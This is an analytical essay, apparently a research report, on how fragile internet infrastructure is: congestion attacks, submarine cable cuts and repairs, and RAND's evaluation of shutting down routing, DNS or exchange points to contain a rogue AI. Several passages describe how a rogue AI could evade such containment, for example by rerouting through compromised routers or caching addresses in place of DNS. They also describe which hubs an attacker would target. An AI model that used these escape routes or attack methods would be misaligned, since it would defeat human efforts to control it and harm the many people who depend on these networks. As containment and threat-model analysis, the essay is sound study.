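Two academic papers examine what could happen if an attacker did this on purpose. *The Coremelt Attack* (Studer and Perrig, 2009) simulated a botnet on a realistic map of the internet and found that it could seriously congest links in the core of the network without sending unwanted traffic to any victim. *The Crossfire Attack* (Kang, Lee and Gligor, 2013) calculated that flooding a small number of links around a chosen region could cut up to 53% of the internet connections to some American states and about a third of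 those to the West Coast.

In both cases the target's own defences would help little. A company can pay to have the traffic addressed to it filtered, but the congestion would be on links that belong to other companies. Those companies would see many small flows that looked ordinary.

The results depend on demanding assumptions. The attacker must have machines in the right places and know accurately which links matter, and the routes must stay the same for long enough. The network operators must also fail to move traffic elsewhere or find the source in time. Both papers estimate damage from simulations or measured routes, and neither team flooded real core internet links to see how operators would respond. Both link capacities and botnets have grown since 2013. The record attack of 2025 could have filled 78 links of 400 gigabits per second each if its traffic had converged on them.

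Such an attack would do the most harm to an AI spread over several sites if the sites' connections shared a few public links. The attacker would first have to find the sites and work out which routes they used. That is easier for a chatbot's front end, whose address has to be public, than for a training site that communicates only with other data centres. Neither a botnet nor a hijacker can reach private fibre between the sites.

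## The Red Sea cable cuts of September 2025

A cut cable breaks every link that runs through it, including private ones. On 6 September 2025, a ship probably dragged its anchor across four submarine cables near Jeddah, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Internet connections slowed across parts of Asia and the Middle East, but Microsoft had rerouted its cloud traffic by the next day. *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) reports that crews needed five months to repair three of the cables, and that the fourth was still out of service in March 2026.

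ThousandEyes lists the damaged cables as SEA-ME-WE 4, IMEWE, FALCON and Europe India Gateway, which all carry traffic between Europe, the Middle East and Asia. *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (Gambrell, 2025) reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks saw slower connections in several countries, including India and Pakistan. Kuwait's authorities reported disruption from the FALCON cut, and customers of the two state-owned networks in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) complained of slow speeds.

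A commercial ship probably cut the cables by accident, according to AP's *Commercial shipping likely cut Red Sea cables that disrupted internet access*. This was also the early view of the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an industry group. Yemen's internationally recognised government linked the cuts to the Houthis, the rebel movement that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea, but the Houthis denied involvement.

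Microsoft warned Azure cloud customers that, from 05:45 UTC, traffic between Asia and Europe through the Middle East might take longer than usual. Traffic on other routes was unaffected. ComplexDiscovery's *Red Sea Cable Cuts Disrupt Connectivity and Expose Global Infrastructure Risks* (2025) reports that the extra delay on Azure ended the following day, when the new routes stabilised.

*Submarine cable cuts at Jeddah impact connectivity in the Indian subcontinent* (Bhatia, 2025) reports that delays between Europe and India jumped at 22:30 UTC on 5 September, more than seven hours before Microsoft's start time. The cables may have broken at different times, or Azure may have had enough spare capacity to absorb the first loss.

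### Longer delays, lost capacity and complete disconnection

Traffic rerouted around a broken cable usually travels further, which adds delay. If the other cables are too full, some traffic gets lost or has to wait. A place loses its connection completely only if it has no other path.

Delay is the best-measured effect of the Red Sea cuts. Bhatia traced packets from a server in Europe to the Indian provider Airtel and found that they went across the Atlantic to Washington, across the United States to Los Angeles, and across the Pacific to India. The round trip took about 335 milliseconds. Light travels through glass at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so the path could have been at most 33,500 kilometres each way.

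Latency rose less on other connections. Particle.news' *Red Sea Cable Cuts Disrupt Asia-Europe Internet Routes*, an automated news summary and so a weak source, reports increases of roughly 20% between Delhi and London and 30% between Mumbai and Frankfurt. A detour through America should add far more than that, so much of the traffic probably stayed on surviving cables or took a shorter detour.

Lost capacity is harder to measure, because only the operators know how much of their traffic a cable carried. But Bhatia saw Airtel announce fewer routes at a large exchange point in Frankfurt. By 15 September, months before the repairs, Airtel's routes were returning and its delays were falling, so it had presumably found room on other cables. Bhatia also estimates that over 90% of the traffic of India's consumer providers stays within the country. Most households may therefore have noticed little,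 but a company whose Indian staff worked on a European server could have depended entirely on the damaged route.

No country appears to have lost its connection completely. Recorded Future's *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity* (2025) collects measurements from other cable breaks, some much worse.

| Where and when | Main effect | Measurement |
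|---|---|---|
| Baltic Sea, November 2024 | Delay | Slight increases on 20–30% of measured paths, with no visible packet loss |
| Europe to India, September 2025 | Delay | 335 milliseconds for a round trip through the United States |
| Bangladesh, April 2024 | Lost capacity | One third of the country's internet capacity |
| Vietnam, February 2023 | Lost capacity | 75% of the country's data transmission capacity |
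| Taiwan's Matsu Islands, February 2023 | Nearly complete disconnection | A backup radio link restored about 5% of the bandwidth |

### Islands with one or two cables

A volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, and the country relied on satellite links for about five weeks. ICPC's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) mentions Tonga as one of the rare cases that attract wide attention, since most cable damage doesn't interrupt service.

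The Matsu Islands, which lie close to the Chinese coast, had two cables to Taiwan's main island. Both failed in February 2023, and the islands didn't regain full internet access until April. The backup was a microwave link, which sends data by radio between towers. When a Matsu cable failed again in February 2025, the operator, Chunghwa Telecom, reported that communications had switched to microwave automatically. Switching automatically saves time, but people may still have to ration the backup link if its capacity is small.

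Satellites are even more limited in capacity. Recorded Future cites a U.S. government figure that they make up only 0.37% of the country's international capacity. Connections through some of them are also slow. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, is almost 36,000 kilometres up. A message and its reply must each go up and down, so they travel about 4 × 36,000 = 144,000 kilometres. This takes 480 milliseconds at the speed of light, which is longer than the detour from Europe to India through America took.

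Satellites in low orbit, such as Starlink's, avoid most of this delay. But in Reuters' *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (2026), the analyst Masha Kotkin calls them a "boutique solution" that can't yet replace cables for millions of users. They could still be very useful to a small group that only needs to send short messages.

### How crews repair a cable

Engineers on shore first estimate where the cable has broken. They can send a pulse of light down the fibre and time its reflection. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reflection returns after 5 milliseconds, it has travelled 1,000 kilometres there and back, and the break is about 500 kilometres away. Long cables need a more elaborate version of this test because they contain amplifiers.

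A ship then sails to the spot. *Multiple subsea fiber cuts in the Red Sea impacting global communications* (2025) describes the repair. The crew lowers a grappling hook, cuts the cable and winches one end aboard. They remove the damaged part and test that end by sending a signal to land. Then they seal it and attach it to a buoy while they fetch the other end. Finally, they join the two ends with a new length of cable and lower the repaired cable to the seabed.

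A repair ship may have to stay in one place for days, according to Scientific American's *Iran's cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet*. The world has about 60 ships that lay and maintain cables, and fewer than 20 of them do only repairs. (Recorded Future puts the total at about 80.) Many of the ships are old, and nearly two thirds of the maintenance fleet will be approaching the end of its working life by 2040. A repair usually costs $1 million to $3 million, and repairs took an average of 40 days in 2023.

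Getting a permit for the repair ship to work in a country's waters can take up much of that time. Recorded Future describes such a delay for AAE-1, one of three cables damaged in the Red Sea in February 2024. TeleYemen, one of the cable's owners, had split into two branches, one of them under Houthi control. Yemen's government refused permission for the repair and investigated the owners, and the work waited until July. Indonesia's shipping rules also delayed the repair of the cable that Bangladesh had partly lost that April.

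The two cables that broke in the Baltic in November 2024 were working again within two weeks, while the Red Sea repairs of 2024 took six months. The repair work at sea is much the same in both places, so most of the difference probably comes from permits, danger and the availability of ships. Mauldin doesn't break down the five months that the later Red Sea repairs took.

### Why cuts at the same time do more damage

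If a country has four identical cables, each 60% full, its traffic would fill 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 cables. If one cable breaks, the other three run at 2.4 / 3 = 80% of their capacity and no traffic is lost. If every repair takes 40 days, the country could suffer four such breaks in a year without losing traffic, as long as crews mended each cable before the next one failed.

Now suppose all four break on the same day and the only available ship mends them in turn.

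| Days since the cuts | Working cables | Share of normal traffic that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0 | 0% |
| 41–80 | 1 | 1 / 2.4 ≈ 42% |
| 81–120 | 2 | 2 / 2.4 ≈ 83% |
| 121–160 | 3 | 100% |

The country loses as much traffic as it normally carries in 40 × (1 + 0.58 + 0.17) ≈ 70 days. The number of cuts and repairs is the same, but the cables can no longer carry one another's traffic, and the later repairs have to wait for the ship.

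Vietnam had something close to this in February 2023, when all five of its working cables were damaged at once. Nearby repair ships were busy, and crews didn't finish the repairs until late November. In the meantime, telecoms companies bought spare capacity on land routes. In May 2024, two cables off South Africa broke while the Red Sea cables damaged that February were still out of service. Microsoft said the two incidents together had reduced capacity for most of its African regions. Kenya moved traffic to another cable, but Tanzania had fewer alternatives and suffered more disruption.

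Cables often break at the same time because they lie close together. In March 2024 a single underwater rockslide in a canyon off Côte d'Ivoire damaged four cables and disrupted the internet in at least 13 countries. AP reports that 15 cables pass through the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. An operator that buys capacity on two of them may not have a backup, because one event could break both. Ponraj points out in *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down* that ordinary measurements often can't show which cable carries a given connection.

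### Accident or sabotage in the Baltic?

An attacker could cut a cable in shallow water by dragging a ship's anchor across it. Captains also drag anchors by accident, so investigators may be able to prove which ship did the damage but not whether it was deliberate.

It can be hard to tell whether a ship damaged a cable deliberately. Swedish, Finnish and Lithuanian investigators concluded that a Chinese ship, the *Yi Peng 3*, severed two Baltic cables with its anchor in November 2024. A month later Finland seized the *Eagle S* on suspicion of damaging a power cable and four internet cables. In January 2025 the *Vezhen* damaged a cable between Latvia and Sweden, and Swedish prosecutors ruled it an accident. Several American and European intelligence services think the Baltic damage in general was probably accidental.

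Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about such threats, argues that states can use anchors against cables because the damage is deniable. Its examples from Taiwan are more suggestive. The *Hong Tai 58* zigzagged over a cable to the Penghu Islands for days in February 2025 before the cable broke, and a Taiwanese court sentenced its Chinese captain to three years in prison. The conviction does not establish that Beijing gave an order. Taiwan also had two cable breaks a week apart in January 2025, which its government attributed to natural deterioration.

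General statistics on cable faults suggest that the cuts were accidental. ICPC counts 150 to 200 faults a year, of which fishing and anchors cause 70–80%. Known deliberate damage and cases of uncertain intent together make up under 1%, by its count, and it believes there has been no verified sabotage by a state since the Second World War. ICPC acknowledges that this belief rests on anecdotal evidence, and a successful deniable attack would be counted as an accident.

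Cutting a cable by dragging an anchor is probably much easier than breaking into a well-run network, but it causes little disruption in a region with many cables. For example, the Baltic cuts of November 2024 interrupted no service. Cables in deep water are also harder to attack, because the ship needs specialised equipment to find and sever them.

### Threats to cables during the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and on 3 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared that the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, was closed. Capacity's *Iran-US war puts subsea cable network on a knife-edge* (2026) reports that Houthi attacks had also made the Red Sea unsafe for commercial ships, so cable repair crews couldn't work safely in either place.

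No public report up to early November describes the war cutting a cable in either waterway. The German Marshall Fund's *Stuck in Hostile Waters* found no deliberate attack on cables as of March, and Reuters wrote on 28 April that they had so far been spared. But the Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) reports direct Iranian strikes on two AWS data centres in the UAE and damage near another in Bahrain.

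The threats to cables became more specific in May, when Iranian media linked to the Guards called for foreign companies to pay fees and for Iranian companies to control all repairs, according to the law firm Steptoe. Windward, a maritime intelligence company, said the threat of fees had led the cable company Alcatel Submarine Networks to pause its repairs in the region. The National (2026) asked Alcatel to confirm this but got no reply.

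In October two Iranian security officials said that Iran had detailed plans to attack cables if the war resumed, and one said that Iran would also try to prevent repairs. EconoTimes' *Iran Guard Cites Hormuz Cables* (2026) reports that a senior official, Mohsen Rezaei, also named data centres and AI facilities as possible targets. An Iran specialist quoted by The Straits Times thinks the threats are meant to make Gulf governments and American companies press Washington not to attack.

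Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) describes three oil tankers and a fishing boat that lingered over cables in the Gulf of Oman. All four switched off their tracking systems at times. Windward, which supplied the data, believes they may have been mapping the cables or placing explosives. The tankers were under U.S. sanctions, which might explain why they hid their locations but not why they slowed down or circled above the cables.

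Cuts in the strait would mainly hurt the Gulf countries. Ynet reports that Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend on these cables for all their international connections. Mauldin, who maps such networks for the research company TeleGeography, disagrees and lists land links from Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar to Saudi Arabia and from Kuwait to Iraq. Those links might not be able to carry all the traffic. The cables lie close together because their owners avoided Iranian waters and laid them all on the Omani side. In March, the company that maintains them had only one repair ship inside the Gulf.

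Iran would risk cutting its own connections if it dragged an anchor there. Mike Constable, a cable consultant, told Scientific American that the stations where cables come ashore are easier targets because drones can reach them.

A cable broke about 11 kilometres off Pakistan's coast in November 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Pakistan Faces Internet Disruptions After Submarine Cable Fault Near Coast*. Dunya News' *Undersea internet cable repairs expected to complete by december 6* (2026) warned of slow connections at busy times until the cable was repaired. The break was well outside both straits, and an accident probably caused it, since accidents are so common.

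### Does Hormuz carry 1% or 30% of the world's traffic?

Published figures for the traffic at risk differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

| Waterway | Figure | What it is a share of | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz | Under 1% | International bandwidth | TeleGeography |
| Red Sea | About 3% | International demand worldwide | TeleGeography |
| Red Sea | About 10% | Traffic between world regions | TeleGeography |
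| Hormuz | 30% | All the world's data traffic | Map from Anadolu Agency |
| Hormuz | 90% | Traffic between Europe and Asia | Map from Anadolu Agency |

The two high figures for Hormuz come from a map by Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency. The blogger mapoftheweek reproduced the map in *Internet Traffic and the Strait of Hormuz* but thought the numbers were greatly exaggerated, because cables would have to make a long detour to enter the Gulf. Mauldin's maps support this, showing that the cables between Europe and Asia run through the Red Sea and stay at least about 900 miles from Hormuz.

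The 90% figure is therefore probably for the Red Sea and was misattributed to Hormuz. ICPC has noticed this mistake in other news reports. Branches may have added to the confusion. A cable system such as AAE-1 can have a main line between Asia and Europe and a side branch into the Gulf, and counting the whole system as passing through Hormuz gives far too large a number.

The 30% figure is harder to explain. The share of all traffic should be smaller than the share of international traffic, because so much data never leaves its own country. TeleGeography's estimate of under 1% is much more credible, since the company specialises in tracking cable capacity. It also shows that an attack in the strait could badly damage Kuwait's internet without most of the world noticing.

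### An AI can reroute traffic but not mend cables

Routers sent European traffic to India through America without anyone having to repair the cables. An AI spread over several continents would benefit from the same rerouting, and it could also move work to better-connected sites. A delay of 335 milliseconds would barely affect copies that exchanged short messages, and someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice it. Lost capacity would be a more serious problem for training across continents.

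An AI without ships and crews would depend on the cable owners to repair a cut cable. They normally make repairs for their other customers, and a rogue AI would benefit too, unless people stopped making repairs or, in the extreme case, cut cables worldwide to isolate it. The AI might try to hire a repair ship, but it would need a willing crew, spare cable and permission to enter the waters where the cable was cut.

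In an ordinary year, repairs keep the number of broken cables low. With 150 to 200 faults a year and an average repair time of 40 days, about 16 to 22 faults are awaiting repair at any time (150 × 40 / 365 ≈ 16 and 200 × 40 / 365 ≈ 22). If repairs stopped everywhere, anchors, fishing gear and natural damage would leave 150 to 200 unrepaired faults after a year, across about 500 cable systems. Some would fall on cables that were already broken, but an AI that relied on the network would still lose routes steadily, even without an attack.

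## RAND's study of shutting down the internet to stop a rogue AI

After the Red Sea cuts, Microsoft's traffic was moving over other routes within a day. A government trying to isolate a rogue AI would have to break far more connections at once and keep them broken. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined whether the United States could do this. He concluded that shutting down the internet might contain a rogue AI but would not eradicate it, and that every method of doing so depends on conditions that would be hard to meet. He told Vox that in discussions of such crises "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

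The paper covers only the most extreme case, in which copies of the AI have spread around the world or soon will, and officials have decided that they pose an imminent and catastrophic threat. Vermeer looks for measures that would work worldwide and that the United States could take quickly and alone. He therefore leaves out cutting the power to particular data centres, although he expects such local steps to be an important part of any real response.

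A shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and existing copies from coordinating. It would also interrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control, military communications and the control systems of power and water companies. *Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues, 2017) proposes measuring a shutdown's precision as the damage inside the target area divided by the total damage. By a similar measure, if a rogue AI's messages made up 1% of the communications that a global shutdown stopped, the shutdown's precision would be 1%.

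| Target | Number | Main conditions, according to Vermeer |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | All or nearly all of the largest carriers | The United States gains control of them at the same moment, and the AI can't find fast routes through smaller networks |
| The DNS root | 13 servers, 12 operators | The United States takes over all 12, the AI needs domain names, and stored copies of the root file don't suffice |
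| Exchange points and submarine cables | 1,000 to 1,500 exchange points, over 600 active or planned cables | Nearly every country agrees, and thousands of people disconnect equipment at hundreds of sites |

### Withdrawing the largest carriers' routes

A Tier 1 network is a carrier so large that it can reach the whole internet through free, reciprocal agreements with the other Tier 1 networks. If all of them withdrew their routes at nearly the same time, Vermeer expects that almost the entire internet would become unreachable. For the rest to become unreachable, the other autonomous systems would have to withdraw their routes too. He puts the total number of autonomous systems at about 200,000, which seems too high, since Huston counted about 77,900 in the routing table at the start of 2026.

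The carriers could make the outage worse by ignoring neighbouring networks when they withdraw routes, as CenturyLink did by accident in 2020. A company whose carrier fails normally withdraws its route through that carrier and relies on another. If the failed carrier keeps announcing the old route, the company's traffic still goes to that carrier and is lost.

Vermeer probably overstates the effect of losing the Tier 1 networks. Two networks that connect directly at an exchange point exchange their own and their customers' routes without needing a Tier 1 carrier. A household could still watch videos from a company that connects directly to its broadband provider. Bhatia's estimate that over 90% of Indian consumer traffic stays in the country also suggests that much of it could continue. The internet would more likely break into many islands, some as large as a country, and copies of an AI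 on the same island could still communicate.

Control of the carriers is the hardest condition to meet. There is no official list of Tier 1 networks, though one can guess which networks qualify from rankings by number of direct and indirect customers. Vermeer thinks most are probably outside the United States. If the U.S. government could compel only the American ones, it might cut the country off from the rest of the world while leaving the other networks running. Monitoring systems would detect the withdrawals, and some operators' equipment would probably start to reverse or filter them automatically.

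Vermeer also thinks the AI would probably respond, perhaps by setting up new routes through smaller networks it controls. Each route would need a physical link and a neighbouring network that accepts the route's announcement. The AI could meet both requirements if it had already broken into many operators' routers, but not if it only rented computers.

### Revoking certificates would remove protection

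Vermeer, drawing on Rothenberger and colleagues, suggests another way to attack routing, through the certificates behind RPKI's signed records. Someone who controlled the authority that issues certificates to the Tier 1 networks could revoke those certificates. Other networks would then reject the Tier 1 networks' routes, making their prefixes effectively invisible.

But Rothenberger and colleagues assumed that every network used BGPsec, a path-signing protocol that almost nobody has adopted, and that nobody could switch it off and return to ordinary BGP. Vermeer acknowledges that low adoption would limit the attack's reach, and he cites a 2022 survey in which only 15% of participants in a routing-security initiative had reviewed or tested an early version of the protocol.

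Besides having limited reach, revocation today would do nearly the opposite of what he describes, because networks accept routes that no signed record covers. In an example using the first section's two prefixes, AS64500 rightfully announces 198.18.0.0/23, and AS64510 tries to hijack half of it with a /24.

| State of the signed records | AS64500's real /23 | AS64510's false /24 |
|---|---|---|
| A correct, strict record exists | Valid | Invalid |
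| The registry revokes the certificate, so the record no longer counts | Not found, still accepted | Not found, now accepted too |
| The registry also signs a false record for AS64510 | Invalid | Valid |

Revocation alone leaves AS64500 online and removes its protection against hijackers. Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner (2024), in *RPKI*, explain that engineers designed the system to "fail open" in this way. About a third of IPv4 prefixes had no valid record in mid-2026, and a network that rejected every route without one would lose contact with all of them. An attack on the software that fetches the records has the same result. If it stops responding, routers discard their stored records after six minutes to two hours, depending on the make, and go back to accepting routes unchecked.

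A registry could do more harm by taking the additional step in the table's last row. Both steps are necessary because one matching record makes a route valid under the rules in *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026). A false record therefore can't invalidate AS64500's route while the true record remains. North Korea's outage shows that a bad record can take real networks offline.

The United States couldn't do this worldwide by taking over one organisation. Validation starts from top-level certificates called trust anchors. *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (2023) describes five separate trust anchors, one for each regional registry, and only one of those registries, ARIN, serves North America. Some networks would also continue to accept the invalid routes, and others could add local exceptions or turn validation off once they understood what had happened. Rothenberger and colleagues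 estimate that recovery from a compromised registry key would take less than 48 hours.

The method could become more powerful if networks adopt strict validation, which accepts only routes with a valid record. Schulmann and colleagues want networks to do this eventually, but they warn that a router without the necessary data would then drop every announcement. Under strict validation, revoking a certificate would disconnect its holder, much as Vermeer describes.

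### Disabling the DNS root

Vermeer considers the DNS root the easier target. Nine of its 12 operators are based in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all American allies. But an order to shut down would have to reach nearly 2,000 server instances around the world. If the three foreign operators refused, their servers could keep answering queries.

Shutting down every root server would not have an immediate effect, because resolvers cache the root's records. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. Resolvers can keep the location of the .com servers for two days. If they fetched their copies at evenly spread times, half would have lost that location after 24 hours and all of them after 48. Some resolvers also check DNSSEC signatures, which prove that a DNS answer is genuine. Rothenberger and colleagues found that the root records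 needed for this check last only 24 hours, so those resolvers would fail sooner.

Vermeer's estimate is therefore reasonable for resolvers that do nothing to prepare. Administrators can also load a saved copy of the root file, which lists the servers for .com and every other top-level domain. The copy would stay useful for some time because those servers' addresses rarely change.

The AI might need the DNS root less than people do. As Vermeer puts it, "DNS is a solution to a human problem". An AI with copies on 10,000 machines could store all their IPv4 addresses, at four bytes each, in 40 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. But it would have to prepare, because much ordinary software looks up names without its user noticing. The AWS failure of October 2025 showed how many services can stop when a single name has no address. An AI that relied on rented cloud machines could have the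 same problem unless it had rewritten its tools.

An attacker who obtained the root's DNSSEC signing key could cause resolvers that check signatures to refuse answers, because they reject any answer whose signature is wrong. DNSSEC therefore fails closed, unlike route validation, which fails open. Vermeer sets this attack aside because DNSSEC adoption is still low. In 2017, resolvers validated only about 13% of queries. The root's operators also have an emergency procedure for publishing a temporary replacement key within 48 hours, although someone would have to install it manually on some resolvers.

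### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

The advantage of physical disconnection over the other methods is that an AI can't use software to route around a missing link if no other link exists. But Vermeer calls a complete physical shutdown impossible on any useful timescale. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 active internet exchange points, while another database lists over 1,000 that have more than one connected network. Even if teams disabled them all, along with every submarine cable and satellite operator, large companies would still have private links to one another and their own fibre networks.

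He is more hopeful about a partial shutdown. A few exchange points, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. He thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 and some key groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic.

Vermeer gives no calculation for this, and it depends on what "disrupt" means. Traffic that lost its usual exchange point would move to other links, as it did after the Red Sea cuts, and the damage would depend on how much spare capacity those links had. The buildings may matter more than the exchange points. Many of the largest exchange points are in a handful of data centres, where networks often also connect privately, so cutting the power to one of these buildings would break both kinds of connection there.

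Vermeer also repeats an estimate that 50–70% of all internet traffic in 2016 went through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, which includes Ashburn. He attributes it to a George Mason University paper. The figure is hard to believe as a share of the world's traffic. When someone in Mumbai watches a film stored in Mumbai, the data doesn't need to pass through Virginia, and most of India's traffic is domestic in this way. If other large countries are at all similar, one American county can't carry half of the world's traffic. The estimate may originally have described something narrower, as the inflated figures for Hormuz probably did.

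An outage in Loudoun County could still do damage far out of proportion to the county's share of traffic. For example, AWS's October 2025 failure in northern Virginia interrupted some customers' work in other regions.

### Would removing the biggest hubs break the internet apart?

Percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks fall apart as they lose nodes, supports the idea of attacking a few important sites. A network can survive losing some nodes because most of the others stay joined in one large cluster. Once the losses pass a certain threshold, that cluster breaks into small pieces.

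Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), derived a formula for the threshold when nodes fail at random. Suppose someone follows a random link to the node at its end. For the cluster to hold together, that node must have at least two links on average, one to arrive by and one to leave by. If k is a node's number of links, the average for nodes reached in this way is

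κ = (average of k²) / (average of k).

This is higher than the plain average because well-connected nodes are at the end of more links. If κ is the value before any failures, the large cluster breaks up when the fraction of failed nodes reaches

p = 1 − 1 / (κ − 1).

Two networks can have different thresholds even if their nodes both average four links. If the links join nodes entirely at random, κ = 5 and the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. If 90% of the nodes have two links and 10% are hubs with 22, the average of k² is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 484 = 52, so κ = 52/4 = 13 and the threshold is 1 − 1/12 ≈ 92%. The second network withstands more random failures because they mostly hit nodes with two links and leave enough hubs to hold the rest together.

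The internet seemed to resemble the second network. Studies at the time found that the share of nodes with k links fell roughly in proportion to k^−2.5, so most nodes had very few links and a few had a great many. For networks with this kind of pattern, called scale-free, Cohen and colleagues estimate κ at about the cube root of the number of nodes. With a million nodes, κ is about 100 and the threshold about 99%. With today's roughly 77,900 autonomous systems, κ would be about 43 and the threshold about 98%. Most surviving nodes would lose contact with one another well before that point, because the large cluster shrinks as nodes fail.

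An attacker who removes the hubs first needs to remove far fewer nodes. Dorogovtsev and Mendes, in *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"*, give an exact condition for this. The large cluster breaks up once the sum of k(k − 1) over the remaining nodes, divided by the original number of nodes, falls to the original average of k. In the second network that average is 4, and the small nodes contribute 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the cluster breaks up when the hubs' contribution falls to 2.2. Each hub adds 22 × 21 = 462 to the sum, so this happens when the remaining hubs number 2.2/462 ≈ 0.5% of the original nodes. The attacker therefore has to remove 9.5% of the nodes, compared with 92% if they fail at random.

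Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), tested random and targeted losses on a map of 6,209 autonomous systems. Removing 2.5% of them at random did not lengthen the average path between the rest. Removing the most connected 2.5%, about 155 networks, more than tripled it, and the system broke into fragments at about 3%, or 186 networks. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001), confirmed mathematically that scale-free networks are sensitive to targeted attacks. Dorogovtsev and Mendes objected that Cohen's group had seriously overestimated how much damage such networks could survive, because its approximation miscounted nodes with only one link.

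If the 3% still held, an attacker today would have to remove about 2,300 autonomous systems, far more than the number of Tier 1 carriers by any count. A single carrier's refusal could also matter a great deal. *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* reports that an attack becomes drastically less efficient if it misses the biggest hub. In that paper's 6,470-node model of the internet, the biggest hub had 1,458 links, enough to reach more than a fifth of the other nodes directly. This supports Vermeer's view that the United States would need nearly all the Tier 1 carriers to cooperate.

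*Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies* finds that an attacker who knows only a little about the hubs does much better than chance. This only seems to conflict with the earlier claim, because an attack with incomplete knowledge can be much less effective than a perfect one and still much more effective than random failure.

In 2005, John Doyle and colleagues raised the more basic objection that engineers don't build the physical internet around giant central hubs. A router can handle only so much traffic in total. One with a capacity of 400 gigabits per second could serve four links of 100 gigabits or 400 links of one gigabit. The routers with the most links therefore tend to be near the edge, where they collect traffic from many slow customer lines, while those in the core have fewer, faster links. Destroying the most connected router would cut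 off its customers but leave the core working.

The maps of autonomous systems have a similar weakness. Each dot represents a whole company, which may have equipment in a hundred cities, and removing the dot means disabling all of that equipment at once. Exchange points don't appear as dots on these maps. Destroying one in Frankfurt would break some of the links of many networks without eliminating any of the networks, so Vermeer can't use the 3% threshold to determine whether destroying 10 or 20 exchange points would be enough.

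The theory also leaves out capacity and business rules, and both omissions make the internet look harder to disrupt than it is. Two networks count as connected even if the only path between them is too congested to use, or runs through a company that won't carry their traffic. *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) notes that the caveats to the famous result about scale-free networks are known to experts but have received much less attention than the result. The research gives good reason to expect attacks on well-chosen targets to do more damage than attacks on random ones, but its percentages are a poor basis for planning a shutdown.

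### How Egypt and Iran shut down their internet

Some governments have disconnected their own countries from the internet. Rothenberger and colleagues list Egypt, Libya, Syria and Iraq, which did so through their control of state-run internet providers. They found no case of a country using such a kill switch against another.

According to Lantern's summary of a study by Dainotti and colleagues, the critical factor in Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown was that a few parties under state control handled the country's international connections. They could withdraw the BGP routes without any special technology. Lantern concludes that a country with fewer than five upstream networks is at much higher risk of a shutdown by a single order.

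Iran cut most of the country off from the global internet on 16 November 2019, during widespread protests. The Wire's *How Iran Turned Off the Internet* reports that the government announced a gradual return of access after five days. Iran imposed national shutdowns again in 2025 and 2026.

These cases show that a government with authority over a few operators can disconnect its own country. They are poor evidence that an outsider could do the same, or that the United States could disconnect the world. The United States has far more networks and international connections than Egypt had, and foreign operators don't take its orders. Even its legal power to shut down the internet at home has been contentious. According to The Wire, a Senate bill from about 2010 that would have allowed an American "internet kill switch" drew heavy criticism and never came to a vote.

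A national shutdown is also easier than the global one Vermeer describes. Egypt only had to close its links to the outside, but a global shutdown would also have to break the links inside every country. If the United States isolated itself from a rogue AI abroad, the AI's copies in Europe and Asia could still communicate with one another.

### Containment would have to last until people found every copy

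All of Vermeer's shutdown methods would leave the AI's copies in place. People would still have to find and delete them, and coordinate the search without the internet. If even one working copy survived until the connections returned, it could spread again. The network would therefore have to stay down until the search was finished, and the harm to everyone else would grow each day.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggest tracing an AI through its IP addresses to the machines it runs on. If all the machines are in data centres, shutting them down is fairly straightforward. If the AI has spread to personal computers, the researchers are unsure whether anyone could shut it down.

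A shutdown could hinder this search, because investigators can't trace traffic once it stops. Vermeer also considers using specialised AI programs to hunt down the rogue copies, but these would have to travel over the same network. He therefore suggests releasing them before cutting connections to limit the rogue AI's further spread. No such programs exist yet, and he calls the idea highly speculative.

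For these reasons, a shutdown makes most sense as a way to buy time when officials already have another way to remove the AI. Vermeer mainly recommends preventing such a crisis and agreeing on plans with other countries and companies beforehand. These agreements would help with the hardest part of every method, which is getting many independent operators to act together.

### Officials who doubted that they could shut things down

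RAND also tested how people with government experience might respond to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers in two-hour sessions.

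In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

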